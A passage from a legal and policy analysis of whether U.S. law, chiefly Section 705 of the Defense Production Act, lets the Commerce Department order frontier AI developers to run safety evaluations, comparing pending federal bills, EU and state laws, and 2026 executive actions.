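The developer's reading of the statute is better, but the prediction is least certain here because a judge might see refusing to run a test that takes only the press of a button as obstruction. The government's chances would fall if experts had to spend a week reading the transcripts. They would also fall if the developer routinely tests every new version, because BIS could then order it to keep the results and ask for them a month later. A judge could point to that option and avoid deciding whether Section 705 ever covers tests.

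One legal advantage of a government-designed test is that BIS can specify exactly what it wants. But the developer's engineers would have to connect unfamiliar software to their model and work out whether a low score reflected the model or a faulty setup. A judge might also ask why officials couldn't run the test themselves. The 20% in the table is an average over very different tests. The government's chances would be about as good as for the rerun if the test were 200 multiple-choice questions, but much worse if it were a simulated company network that took weeks to set up.

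Only the novice trial measures how much a model helps someone with no laboratory experience, since a model can do well on biology questions and still be of little use to such a person. That is the strongest argument for running a trial, but it doesn't show that Section 705 lets BIS order one. The developer would have to hire a laboratory, get an ethics review and recruit volunteers, and neither the developer nor BIS can compel anyone to take part. The court that struck down the FDA's pediatric rule expected clearer words from Congress before an agency could order studies of people, and another court would probably expect the same here.

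### What the tests would cost

Automated tests can be cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran AI agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or about $1.84 a run. At that price, the developer could give version 4 ten attempts at each of 50 tasks for about $920, plus an engineer's time. Long tasks and expensive models would cost more.

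Realistic hacking tests cost more, but still not much for a large company. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had AI agents and ten professionals look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of their own agent cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. Those figures leave out preparing the network and supervising the agents, which may well cost more than running them.

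Human trials are much slower. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025 for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Participants attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus; some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, or roughly four people against five. So a developer could run a trial for a whole summer and still be unable to tell BIS whether its model helps novices with these tasks.

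None of these tests would cost a leading developer enough to support an objection based on burden alone. The costs matter more to how a judge reads the statute. A $920 rerun looks a little like checking a record, whereas a three-month trial looks like research the government would normally pay for.

### Suing before the deadline

A developer that objected to the last three demands could sue BIS before the answers were due. The government would probably argue the suit was too early, citing two Supreme Court decisions, *FTC v. Claire Furnace Co.* (1927) and *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964). In both, the plaintiffs challenged federal demands that had no force until a court enforced them. The Court told them to wait, because they could make their arguments when the government went to court and would suffer no harm in the meantime.

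The Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) limits that rule. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed 28 categories of documents, including the names of many donors, from a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women. Lower courts dismissed the group's lawsuit because no judge had yet ordered it to hand anything over. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in April. It held that the demand was already doing harm because people who value their privacy may stop giving as soon as they hear about it.

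A developer has no donors who might be deterred, so it would need to show some other present harm. The obvious one is the risk of prosecution, which doesn't depend on a court order. A developer that waited to be sued would therefore face a risk that the companies in *Claire Furnace* did not. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge EPA's order to restore wetlands on their land without waiting for EPA to sue them, partly because their potential fines were growing every day.

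Congress also seems to have left actions under the Act open to ordinary judicial review. The U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* exempts regulations under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of Title 5, which contain the usual procedures for federal agencies, but doesn't mention the sections on judicial review, which begin at 701. If BIS put a testing requirement in a regulation, a developer could probably challenge it as soon as it was final. The developer would also have a fairly good case for suing over a compulsory survey with a deadline. A subpoena would be harder to challenge early, because the Act provides a court procedure for enforcing it and a judge might tell the developer to wait for that.

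A developer would have little time to challenge a demand, though Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days. Complying under protest while a challenge is pending works better for documents than for tests. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an appeal could continue after the tax authorities had received disputed tapes, since a judge could still order them to return or destroy their copies. A judge could likewise order BIS to destroy a test report, but the developer would still know the result, and someone who later sued the developer could request it.

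### Answering some demands and refusing others

The developer could instead answer the first four demands, explain in writing why it thinks the other three are unlawful, and wait. This would show that it wasn't ignoring the survey and would leave the court with a narrow dispute about testing.

Since BIS couldn't use a subpoena to make a company run a test, the government would probably use the Act's general enforcement provision. Under the U.S. Code, it can do so as soon as the President believes a company "is about to" break the law, so it wouldn't have to wait for the deadline to pass. But it would have to show that refusing to run the test violates the Act, which is the point in dispute.

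Waiting forces the government to go to court and defend its reading of Section 705, but it also leaves the developer exposed to prosecution, and a written objection based on a lawyer's advice might not protect it. Most companies would find that risk hard to accept over a $920 test. Refusing is more realistic for the novice trial, where the law is much more clearly on the developer's side.

### Who could sue, and why nobody did in 2024

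Federal courts hear cases only from people or organizations with a concrete injury. After the 2023 executive order, several prominent Republican officials called its use of the Act unlawful, and there was much talk of a lawsuit. But Bullock expected any challenge to the proposed rule would probably have to come from a developer it covered. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, for example, could file critical comments but had no AI model to report on.

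A trade association can also sue on behalf of members who have been harmed. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has challenged state internet laws this way. If at least one member had received the demand, an association could sue and spare the developer some of the publicity of suing the government itself. An outside testing company could presumably also sue if BIS sent an order directly to it.

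The leading developers had little to gain from a lawsuit in 2024, since they had already agreed to share similar information. The answers took little effort to produce, and going to court to avoid describing their safety tests would have looked bad. They may also have wanted to stay on good terms with BIS, which controls exports of advanced technology. A company that expected tougher demands later might have benefited from a court victory, but none of them seems to have thought the rule dangerous enough to challenge.

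An order to run tests would give developers more reason to sue, though perhaps not enough to produce a lawsuit every time. Baker, quoted by Rozenshtein, observed that the government can sometimes get what it wants just because it might have the power to demand it. BIS might get the rerun by asking for it firmly. Developers will sue over larger threats, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's treatment of it in 2026.

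### Whether a report is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, so a developer might object that a compulsory report violates it. The hedge fund in *Full Value* made the same argument. The D.C. Circuit rejected it for information that went only to the Securities and Exchange Commission, comparing the requirement to the duty to report income to the tax authorities. The court asked only whether the requirement was a rational way to achieve its purpose, a standard the government can easily meet. A demand for test reports and tables of results would almost certainly meet it.

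A developer would prefer to rely on *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2024. A California law required online businesses to write a report on each product children were likely to use, covering risks such as exposure to harmful content. The businesses also had to plan how to reduce those risks before children used the product, and give the reports to the state's attorney general on request. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. According to Business 2 Community, it also rejected California's argument that the reports weren't compelled speech because they were confidential. In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Goldman thought the decision cast doubt on other laws that require risk assessments, including those for AI.

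The two decisions can be reconciled. California wanted businesses to give their opinion on what might harm children and then act to reduce that harm, which could mean removing lawful speech. BIS would be asking how many hacking tasks a model had solved, and the developer could answer without changing anything. The demand for an estimate is more open to challenge. "What score do you expect version 4 to get?" is probably safe, but "How dangerous do you think version 4 is?" seems much closer to the California law, as does making a developer justify skipping a test. The wording is especially important because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts.

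*First Choice* helps developers a little more. The Supreme Court held that demanding donors' names caused harm even with a promise of confidentiality. But the Court was protecting people's freedom to support a cause in private, and a model's test score doesn't reveal anyone's associations.

An order to run a test differs from an order to report information because the developer has to do something as well as report on it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. If that is right, an order to run those weights on a set of tasks would be hard to attack as a restriction on speech. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) argues more broadly, in a brief supporting Anthropic, that the First Amendment protects the company's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Even on that view, an ordinary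 evaluation doesn't change the design. The objection would be stronger if BIS wanted to test a version without safeguards and the developer had to create it. That would be closer to the forced retraining that Rozenshtein thought would raise novel First Amendment questions.

If BIS told the developer to post version 4's hacking score on its website, BIS would probably lose before a court reached the First Amendment, because Section 705 lets the government obtain information for itself but doesn't let it make a company publish that information. If a court did reach the First Amendment, the outcome might depend on what the company had to say. Courts allow the government to require some plain facts in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" had to mention that losing clients might still owe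 costs. A bare score might qualify as that sort of fact, but a warning that the model could help terrorists would be much easier to challenge.

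## Would a testing mandate need new legislation?

A testing mandate would probably need new legislation. BIS can already collect the results of tests that developers have run, but without a new law it couldn't be confident of winning in court if it ordered them to run tests. Several federal bills would come close to requiring evaluations, but none had become law by December 2026. The European Union already requires evaluations.

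### Who holds which view

Section 705 is best read as covering reporting but not testing, though nobody seems to have defended that whole reading in print. Bullock defended compulsory reports in 2024 but did not discuss an order to run tests. LawAI thought a licensing system would need new legislation, but licensing is a much bigger step than requiring tests. Ball and Frazier addressed a closer question when they doubted that the government could make developers submit models for vetting.

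No lawyer in the public debate appears to have argued that Section 705 authorizes testing orders. Baker wrote only about collecting information. The government would have to make the argument itself, and it would do best to start by ordering a short automated benchmark.

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to explicitly authorize even the reporting, while Mehra and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation doubted that the Act supported the government's demands at all. None of them discussed whether Section 705 could support an order to run tests.

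BIS probably doesn't need express authority to collect reports, but it would still benefit from having it. President Trump ended the 2023 reporting program without Congress, and Section 705 may lapse with the rest of the Act if Congress misses the deadline to renew it. A President couldn't repeal a permanent reporting law alone, and the law wouldn't need renewal.

Two leading developers have asked Congress for compulsory testing. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent safety testing for the most powerful models (Quartz, 2026). The same month, OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, evaluate models before release (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI's plan and a bill that Anthropic later drafted would also override state AI laws, which BIS could not do with a survey, so the proposals are not admissions that current law cannot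 require testing.

### Government testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The most direct federal bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to participate in a testing program that the Energy Department would set up within 90 days. Developers would also have to give the department whatever it needed to carry out the program, which could include code, training data and model weights.

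Under the bill, the Energy Department would design and run the tests, some of them classified, and developers would have to submit to them. The department would use red teams with skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors" and, where feasible, arrange for outside assessors. The bill lists model weights by name, so nobody would have to argue, as they would under Section 705, about whether weights count as property or documents.

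A developer that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. After 30 days it would owe at least $30 million, or 3,000 times the maximum fine under Section 705.

The bill bans release only if the developer doesn't take part in testing, so a developer that cooperated could release a model even if it performed alarmingly. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, so a developer might argue that it could release a model partway through. The bill directs the department to "offer" testing, which sounds optional, but a court would probably give more weight to the developer's duty to participate, since the fine would otherwise make little sense.

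The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Audits in the Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, section 111 would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and section 112 would require developers to obtain a form of third-party audit. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would need an audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026)).

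An audit may not involve any new testing. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan might read old test reports and interview staff without running the model. If the plan called for few tests, the developer could pass the audit having done very little testing.

According to DLA Piper, the draft would also write CAISI into law, with a director who would oversee evaluations of AI systems. That would make CAISI harder for a later administration to abolish. But creating a testing agency does not by itself require a developer to submit its models for testing.

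In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. The sponsors never introduced the whole draft and instead turned its central part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### How close the FRONTIER Act comes to a testing mandate

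Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts the heaviest duties on the biggest companies. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed verification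 organization.

The bill requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't require any particular test, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. If those requirements included a hacking test for every new model, a developer that skipped the test would break the law.

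A developer could object that "assessing" a model does not require running it. Its engineers might assess a new model by extrapolating from an older one, much as they could answer a Section 705 survey with an estimate. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "testing".

The rules for very large developers go further. The Under Secretary could order such a developer to obtain an "ad hoc assessment" at any time, if necessary to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, check on corrective action or monitor a significant change in risk. Section 705 contains no comparable power. The bill defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, so some assessments might involve only documents and interviews. But a verifier could hardly reproduce a test result without rerunning the test, and the bill gives verifiers access to the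 developer's systems and staff.

Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a license, and the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this approach because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. As a result, the bill does not specify which tests a developer would face.

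A very large developer that refused an assessment or denied a verifier access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction. These remedies are much clearer than the ones BIS would have if a developer refused to run a test under Section 705.

The requirements are weakest for developers in the lowest tier, which don't need a safety framework. A developer's report on a new model must include the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, so a developer without one could apparently run no tests and truthfully report none.

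### What the FRONTIER Act would do to other powers

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other official, including the President, could use another law to restrict a model on that ground, unless that law expressly referred to the Secretary's power. A developer could sue to block any official who tried.

This would not affect ordinary Section 705 surveys, because a demand for existing test results does not restrict anything. An order to run tests before a release might be different. If BIS justified the order by citing an imminent catastrophe, and the developer had to delay the release to comply, the developer could argue that BIS had restricted the model in a way the new law forbade.

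Passing the bill would also weaken the government's reading of Section 705. When Judge Kennedy struck down the FDA's pediatric rule, he relied partly on the separate program that Congress had chosen. A developer could similarly argue that Congress had decided when the Commerce Department may order assessments, and that BIS should not use a 1950 law to get around those limits.

The bill is much weaker evidence while it is pending. A member of Congress may sponsor a testing bill because current law doesn't allow testing orders, or because the executive branch isn't issuing any.

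### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. As Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

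Outside evaluators would do the testing and have a lot of freedom to design it. The draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves, a weakness that Stanciuc credits Shakeel Hashim with pointing out. Developers would have reason to choose lenient evaluators, and Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That remedy would be of little use against a developer that refused to be evaluated, because the refusal would not prove that the model was dangerous and an evaluation might be the only way to find out.

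Anthropic had asked for more in June, according to Khan, when it proposed a system modeled on aviation safety that would let the government block models that failed their tests. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's ideas into legislative language but left out some of what the company wanted Congress to pass (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

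Another bill may matter more than any of these. Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing it, and described it as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not released the bill's text, so it was unclear whether it would require tests.

### Whether renewing the Defense Production Act would help

The main proposal to renew the Defense Production Act would not add a testing power to Section 705. Representative Warren Davidson offered it in June 2026 as an amendment to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would renumber Section 705 by moving the Act's general provisions from Title VII to Title III. It would also raise the fine and add a privacy limit, but neither change would let BIS order an evaluation.

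Davidson's amendment would also narrow Title I. The President could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to deal with a declared emergency, and normally for no more than a year. That would make it harder to ration AI chips to developers that agreed to evaluations, which was already a doubtful use of Title I.

Another short extension in December would leave the argument over testing where it is.

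### What European and state laws require

Unlike Section 705, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate certain models. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must "perform model evaluation" using up-to-date methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills.

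European lawmakers created a separate power to test models rather than relying on a power to request information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself and request access to it. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The three main state laws focus mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier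 developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Publish | Report to government | Independent audit | Run tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not in this article | Serious incidents | Not in this article | Yes, including adversarial testing |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | Incidents, within 15 days | No | No specified tests |
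| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incidents, within 72 hours | No | No specified tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework | Safety incidents | Yes, every year from 2028 | No specified tests |

A state law can still lead to testing indirectly. Under SB 53, a developer must keep the promises in its published framework or face financial penalties, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. If the framework says the developer will test every new model for hacking ability, the developer has to do so. But the developer writes the framework, so it can choose a test its models are likely to do well on.

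These laws also make Section 705 more useful. A developer that offers a large model in Europe must have records of its adversarial testing. Because those records already exist, BIS could demand a copy without ordering new tests. However, the records would cover the tests the developer chose to satisfy European regulators, which might not be the ones American officials wanted.

The FRONTIER Act would block states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed that clause at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Khan's criticism of OpenAI's plan applies here too. If Congress overrides state laws before a federal system is working, there may be a period when neither is in effect. BIS could then have fewer test results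 to request.

### How the government got access to models in 2026

The Trump administration began testing new models without a law requiring it. In June 2026, the President signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers are asked to let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Director of the National Security Agency sets and applies the standard for which models are covered.

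The program is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has put pressure on developers in other ways. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

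Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. If a model needed a license, a developer with customers around the world could hardly release it normally without one. The department could therefore ask for access or test results and would probably get them, even if it had no power to order either.

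Like a reactor operator, a developer that needs an export license would have that license at stake. A court might allow the Commerce Department to attach testing conditions to it. But that power would come from export control law, which has its own limits, and would not change the meaning of "obtain information" in the Defense Production Act.

A developer's cooperation does not show that the government could have compelled it. Anthropic and OpenAI had commercial reasons to settle quickly, whatever they thought of the law.

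The pressure would also fail in some important cases. Export controls give the government less leverage over a developer that keeps a powerful model for its American staff and doesn't plan to release it. A later administration could drop the program or apply it only to companies it disliked. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

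### What a testing clause would need to contain

Congress could create a testing mandate in a few sentences. In plain words, the central clause might read:

> Before releasing a covered model or putting it into wide use inside the company, a developer must run the evaluations that the Secretary of Commerce has prescribed and send the Secretary the results. If the Secretary chooses an approved outside tester instead, the developer must give that tester the model, computing time and technical help it reasonably needs.

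The words "must run the evaluations" are the most important because they require the developer to test its model, whereas Section 705 only requires it to provide information. The second sentence deals with the questions an inspection would raise, such as whether officials may run a model and how much help they can demand. Covering internal use is important because a model can cause harm before its developer sells it.

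Congress would also have to define which models the mandate covers. The American bills set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which is easy to check but can become outdated as developers learn to build capable models with less computation. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. A better clause would allow both and require new tests after a developer substantially changed a model.

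The Secretary should prescribe the tests by regulation, so that developers can comment on the methods and know the conditions in advance. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure some dangers, including loss of control over a model. Congress could let the Secretary require tests for hacking first, since usable ones exist, and add tests for other dangers when the methods are good enough.

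If the government or an outside tester runs the evaluation, the law needs a deadline. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI did not finish in time, which protects developers from indefinite delays. But an understaffed CAISI would regularly miss the deadline, so developers could often release models before testing was finished. Congress could allow one short extension and give the agency enough money to do the work.

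Someone also has to pay for the tests. Developers can easily afford automated tests, so it would be reasonable to charge them. The government might help pay for a long trial that uses human volunteers, especially if it wanted the results for general research. Congress should require that dangerous details be kept confidential, as Section 705 already does when a company asks.

A developer that refuses should face a daily civil penalty and be barred from releasing the model until it complies. It should also be able to challenge the order in court before the penalties begin. Congress would have to decide separately whether a bad result should block a release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows that a law can require testing without requiring a model to pass.

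The simplest way for Congress to authorize mandatory testing would be to add "and to require the performance of tests" to Section 705, perhaps when it next renews the Act. But that would let the government order tests, under threat of jail, in every industry the Act reaches, from steel to pharmaceuticals. The power would also be at risk each time the Act came close to expiring. A separate law limited to powerful AI models would avoid these problems, though it would probably be harder to pass than an extra line in a renewal bill.
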